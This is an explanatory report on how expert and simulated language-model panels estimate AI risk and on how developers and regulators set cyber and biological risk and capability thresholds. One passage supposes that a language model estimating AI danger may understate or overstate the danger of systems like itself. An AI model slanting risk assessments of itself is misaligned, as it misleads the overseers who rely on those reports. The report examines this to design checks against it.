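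The seed questions were exam questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. They measured a model's knowledge of academic and professional facts and how well its confidence matched its accuracy. None involved estimating the probability that an attack succeeds or a number of criminals. Colson and Cooke warn that human experts' general knowledge doesn't predict their performance in a specialist field, and the same is probably true of models. MMLU has also been public since 2020, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that their weights may not carry over to questions unlike the seed questions.

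### What agreement with humans can show

Human experts' answers are a weak standard for judging simulated experts, because the humans can be wrong. In the Active Site trial, the virologists' median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. A simulated panel that reproduced the virologists' answers would have been just as wrong. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from human experts among the obstacles to AI risk modelling.

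Lorenz and Fritz accept much of this. They treat agreement with humans only as supporting evidence, and say that a method must first pass the tests on known scores and respond sensibly to new information. A method that fails those tests should be rejected, but one that passes could still be wrong about criminals, because predicting benchmark scores is a different task and success at it, like the scores themselves, may not carry over to real-world harm.

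Agreement among the simulated experts is even weaker evidence. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave first answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the feedback round, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only shrank to 4.4. Replacing the five specialists in the Cybench study with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results by only two or three points. If the errors of five personas have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the error variance by only 8%. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the disagreement between models. This is better than relying on personas, but models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text and may share mistakes too.

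These comparisons will be harder to repeat with newer models because the human answers to both cyber studies are now public. The training data of a model trained since then may include those answers, so its agreement with the experts would prove little. Organisers could avoid this by recording a simulated panel's forecasts before the results of an uplift trial come out, then scoring the simulated and human experts against the same outcome.

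A language model that estimates the danger of AI may be assessing systems like itself. *Scalable Delphi* used some models that were themselves among the systems being assessed. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the systems with published Cybench scores, and Llama-4 Maverick was among those on BountyBench. A model might underrate the danger of such systems, or exaggerate it because of how its developer trained it to talk about AI. The results so far are mixed. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted far more ransomware groups than the humans did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower quantities. But two models with different prompts are too few to rule out a bias. Researchers could check whether each model makes larger errors about its own scores than about other models' scores. A company that uses a simulated panel to help decide whether its own model is safe to release should at least include competitors'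 models.

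## How thresholds have been set, and what experts contributed

Experts can estimate how likely harm is when a model has a given ability. Setting a threshold also requires someone to decide how much risk to accept, which is a value judgment that even a perfect risk estimate would not settle.

### Keeping the two questions apart

Suppose the quiz league's committee asks whether a new chatbot is too risky to ignore. Ruth thinks 5% of cheats would succeed with it, at a cost of £250 a year. She would accept only £200, so she says it is too risky. Lewis thinks 9% would succeed, at a cost of £450, but he would accept £500, so he says it's fine. Ruth objects even though she expects less harm than Lewis, so the committee would learn nothing about chatbots from a vote. If the committee asks only for success rates, the average is 7%, or £350 a year, which it can compare with its own £400 limit.

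Regulators set very different limits, as Koessler and colleagues show with examples for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, a yearly chance of one in a million is acceptable and one in 10,000 is not. The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times as strict, at one in 100 billion and one in a billion. Some of the gap may come from how much activity each limit covers, but it is still far wider than the 200-fold range covering the middle half of the outbreak forecasts made before the Active Site result.

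Choosing which figure from an expert elicitation to compare with a risk limit is a value judgment, even though it looks like a technical detail. Righetti's six specialists estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic if both of his AI thresholds were crossed. Their median was 0.6%, and their combined range was 0.08% to 4.3%. If a government accepted a chance of no more than 1%, the risk would be within that limit at the median but above it at the top of the range. Choosing between those figures means deciding how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues list this decision among the trade-offs behind any risk threshold, along with how to weigh benefits against harms and how much the cost of safeguards should count.

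### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides on the risk threshold. Analysts then build risk models that trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, they look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold. The quiz committee did this when it used its £400 limit to set its capability threshold at a chatbot that can answer 70% of last year's questions.

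A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after an unwelcome estimate, that the risk is acceptable. It also helps a company treat different dangers consistently. Otherwise, its biological threshold might allow ten times as much expected harm as its cyber threshold without anybody noticing. Koessler and colleagues also thought that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Giving likelihood too little weight can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

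The main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. In SaferAI's Cybench pilot, two groups of experts gave estimates that could turn the same risk threshold into very different capability thresholds. Suppose a criminal group's chance of completing the malware step must not exceed 50%. On Group A's estimates, a model would cross that threshold when it could solve the fourth task, which took the fastest human team about four hours. On Group B's estimates, a model could solve the hardest task the experts considered and still be below the threshold.

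Koessler and colleagues accept that this is the main weakness of risk thresholds, and recommend that they inform decisions without determining them. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests, but would not automatically have to cancel a release. It could also keep a capability threshold unchanged if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is sensible given how wrong experts have been about novices in laboratories and about AI benchmarks, but it also lets a company ignore an inconvenient estimate, which the risk threshold was meant to prevent.

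A company that sets a capability threshold by intuition instead of explicit estimates still relies on a belief about how likely harm is, but outsiders can't examine that belief. When estimates are poor, a company has reason to publish their range and the disagreement behind its threshold, and to revise the threshold when better evidence arrives.

If a low risk estimate allows a release, the company has a reason to produce one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require more assessors, including outsiders, or have a different assessor judge each step of an attack so that nobody can easily skew the overall estimate. But assessors judging separate steps may imagine different attack routes, so they would all need to work from the same detailed route.

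The limit must also match the question the experts answered. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three together. Likewise, a panel's estimate of the risk from biological attacks alone should be compared with a stricter limit than an estimate that covers every kind of attack.

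### The Oxford survey

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked people how they thought thresholds should work. The researchers, from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of the 379 invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and the number of people answering fell from about 160 at the start of the survey to about 113 at the end.

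The team also ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website, where anyone could answer six open questions. Forty-five people responded, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. Respondents could raise points the researchers had not thought of, but the sample was self-selected. Twelve respondents emphasised expert assessment, ten suggested scenario planning and eight wanted public consultation. One objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

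The table gives the survey's average ratings for some of the statements most relevant to expert elicitation.

| Statement, in shortened form | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes thresholds hard to set | 1.23 |
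| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Capability thresholds should rest on threat models | 1.05 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Capability thresholds should rest on uplift studies | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

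Respondents agreed more about who should not set thresholds than about how to set them. They gave almost equal support to setting a risk threshold by expert opinion, by limits from other industries (0.61) or by cost-benefit analysis (0.59). The statement about expert opinion mixes the two questions that this section began with. A respondent might want experts to estimate the risk but not to decide how much of it the public should bear, and couldn't express that with a single rating.

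Support for the proposal by Koessler and colleagues was mild and differed by sector. On whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, people in the private sector averaged −0.08 and everyone else averaged 0.70, with a 95% interval for the gap of 0.36 to 1.2. However, comparisons like this appear to include only 12 people from the private sector and 33 from elsewhere, because all the averages that Schuett and colleagues print for them are multiples of 1/12 for the private sector and 1/33 for everyone else. The private-sector respondents may have had an interest in avoiding strict rules, or may have had less faith in the estimates.

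Schuett also co-wrote the risk-threshold proposal, and the survey gave respondents definitions based partly on it. The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they are. The survey is useful evidence of what respondents would consider a legitimate process, but their agreement is not evidence that the process produces accurate estimates.

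### Cyber thresholds as probabilities

In a proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) tried to make the factual side of a threshold more precise. Their paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, examined the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published. Most were yes-or-no tests of ability that used words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and gave no probabilities.

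A few companies included numbers in their thresholds. Magic, a developer of coding models, referred to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta referred to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested counting a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this figure. These numbers make a threshold easier to test, but none of them is a probability of harm.

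Jackson and colleagues also criticise companies for comparing each new model with those already available. If every release adds only a little to what rival models can do, each company may find its own addition acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

They propose using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Suppose the quiz committee thinks there is a 30% chance that a new chatbot is quick enough to use under the table. If it is, 20% of cheats will succeed, and if it isn't, 5% will. The overall success rate is then

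0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%,

and with 50 attempts a year the expected loss is £475, above the £400 limit. If a test shows that the chatbot is quick, the expected loss rises to £1,000, and if it is slow, the loss falls to £250. So the committee knows which fact is worth testing. The network also works backwards. If the committee catches someone who has successfully used the chatbot, the chance that it is quick rises from 30% to 63%.

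For phishing, the variables might include how convincing the messages are, who the attackers are, how often defences detect an attack and how quickly defenders adapt. Analysts would update the network with test results and incident reports, and could then see how close the risk was to a threshold.

Experts would help choose the variables and arrows, supply probabilities where data are missing, and judge whether the finished network makes sense. Jackson and colleagues suggest collecting estimates with Cooke's method, SHELF or IDEA. A variable with four possible states that depends on three others with three states each needs 81 probabilities, three for each of 27 combinations, since the fourth follows from the rest. That is more than four days' work at the pace the IDEA guide recommends. Simpler variables take less work, but a variable that allows only success or failure leaves out partial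 success.

The proposal suggests that analysts could weight an expert's estimate by how confident the expert is, treating it as equivalent to a certain number of observations. This looks risky, because experts' confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy. Suppose Ruth says that 10% of cheats succeed, and the analyst counts this as 20 attempts with two successes. The league then observes 30 real attempts, of which nine succeed. The combined estimate is 11 out of 50, or 22%. If Ruth is so sure that the analyst counts her answer as 170 attempts, the combined estimate is only 13%, even though 30% of the real attempts succeeded. A weight based on seed questions would be safer.

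The proposed network could report the probability that a risk is "Low", "Medium", "High" or "Intolerable". Jackson and colleagues say that defining "intolerable" is a challenge for society, not for statistics, but a reader who sees a 20% chance of "Intolerable" risk might mistake the label for a statistical finding. It would be clearer to have the network report probabilities of stated amounts of harm, and to apply the limit on what is tolerable afterwards.

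### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Because the threshold is worded in terms of ability, evaluators can test for it without estimating how many criminals exist or how much damage they would do.

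OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model. It based the conclusion on several days of internal tests and on "expert assessments". That phrase could cover anything from a conversation among employees to a scored panel of outsiders, so readers cannot tell from it alone how independent the experts were or whether they disagreed.

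OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first model to reach the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity, and had said before the launch that only a group of testers would initially be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

The rating does not measure expected harm, which also depends on who can access the model, how well the safeguards work and what attackers choose to do.

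Google DeepMind's cyber threshold relies more heavily on such estimates. Jackson and colleagues report that the company's 2025 framework sets the threshold at enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed this threshold, because expected harm also depends on attackers and victims. The bottleneck study by Rodriguez and colleagues relied on Google's own security experts, which gives some idea of who supplies judgments about attacks at the company.

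### Biological thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

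Anthropic described its earlier decision that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 as "much less clear" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups, so the decision depends heavily on when such help amounts to replacing an expert. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the Mythos 5.1 decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such work is hard to avoid when testing whether a model can replace rare specialists, but it makes the choice of specialists especially important.

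Anthropic and OpenAI also treated doubt differently in their statements. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical ability, while Anthropic judged that its model probably fell short of CB-2. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has reached a threshold. A company that acts whenever it can't rule this out should strengthen its safeguards, but one that acts only when the threshold has more likely than not been reached need not. A company should therefore choose which rule it will use before it asks the experts. OpenAI and Anthropic were assessing different dangers, so the difference between their statements doesn't prove that one is generally more cautious.

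Anthropic has also used numerical cut-offs for uplift trials, which raise a related problem. The quiz league's baseline loss is £200 and its limit is £400, so if nothing else changes, the cut-off is a doubling of the cheats' success rate. If the baseline were £100, the cut-off would be a fourfold increase. With the £200 baseline, if chatbots also led twice as many people to cheat, the loss would reach £400 even at the original success rate, so any uplift would exceed the limit. A cut-off therefore depends on several factual estimates and a decision about acceptable harm. Unless a company publishes the estimates and the decision, outsiders can't tell whether its cut-off came from expert estimates or from its own sense of what seemed alarming.

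Google DeepMind is more specific about its evidence for Gemini 3 Pro. To find scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and the judgment of its own experts. It calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" and uses them to decide which scenarios deserve attention. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, since a rough estimate can help rank scenarios even if it is too weak to base a release decision on. But "expert surveys" could mean a small informal poll or a study as large as the Forecasting Research Institute's, and the two would deserve very different amounts of trust.

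Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes how the company turns scenarios into thresholds. The company identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. This procedure identifies what would make harm possible, but not how likely it is. In a 2025 update, Google DeepMind added that its assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. Making these decisions explicit helps separate values from facts, provided the company also explains who makes them.

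### Outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes procedures for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports and giving them access. Outside reviewers can catch errors and omissions, as Righetti's reviewers did. A company that also wants an independent check on its conclusion should ask some reviewers for private estimates before showing them its report.

Google DeepMind says it involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". It updated its framework in April 2026, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. A company can publish how many experts it consulted, how many worked for it, how far apart their answers were and how it combined them, even though internal experts may know the models best and some information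 about weapons has to stay secret.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to modelling and estimating systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from these models. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and specialists have not agreed on what qualifies. A company could therefore try to comply with a scored panel, a group discussion or a simulated panel, although the evidence for these methods differs greatly.

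Under the Code's 2025 text, companies should also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. There are exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for companies that search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. Independent testing helps establish what a model can do, but it doesn't ensure that independent experts estimate the resulting harm.

American state law has begun to specify how much harm counts as catastrophic. According to the workshop paper, California's SB 53 requires leading developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures define how severe the harm must be but not how likely it must be before a company has to act, even though a one-in-ten chance of a disaster calls for a very different response than a one-in-a-million chance.

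Some workshop participants thought that developers should build the basic risk models and that independent evaluators should check and challenge them. They also discussed a conflict of interest, since an organisation that helps a company build its risk model should not later audit it. To limit what attackers could learn, they suggested sharing the full scenarios and probabilities only with trusted technical bodies and publishing the main conclusions.
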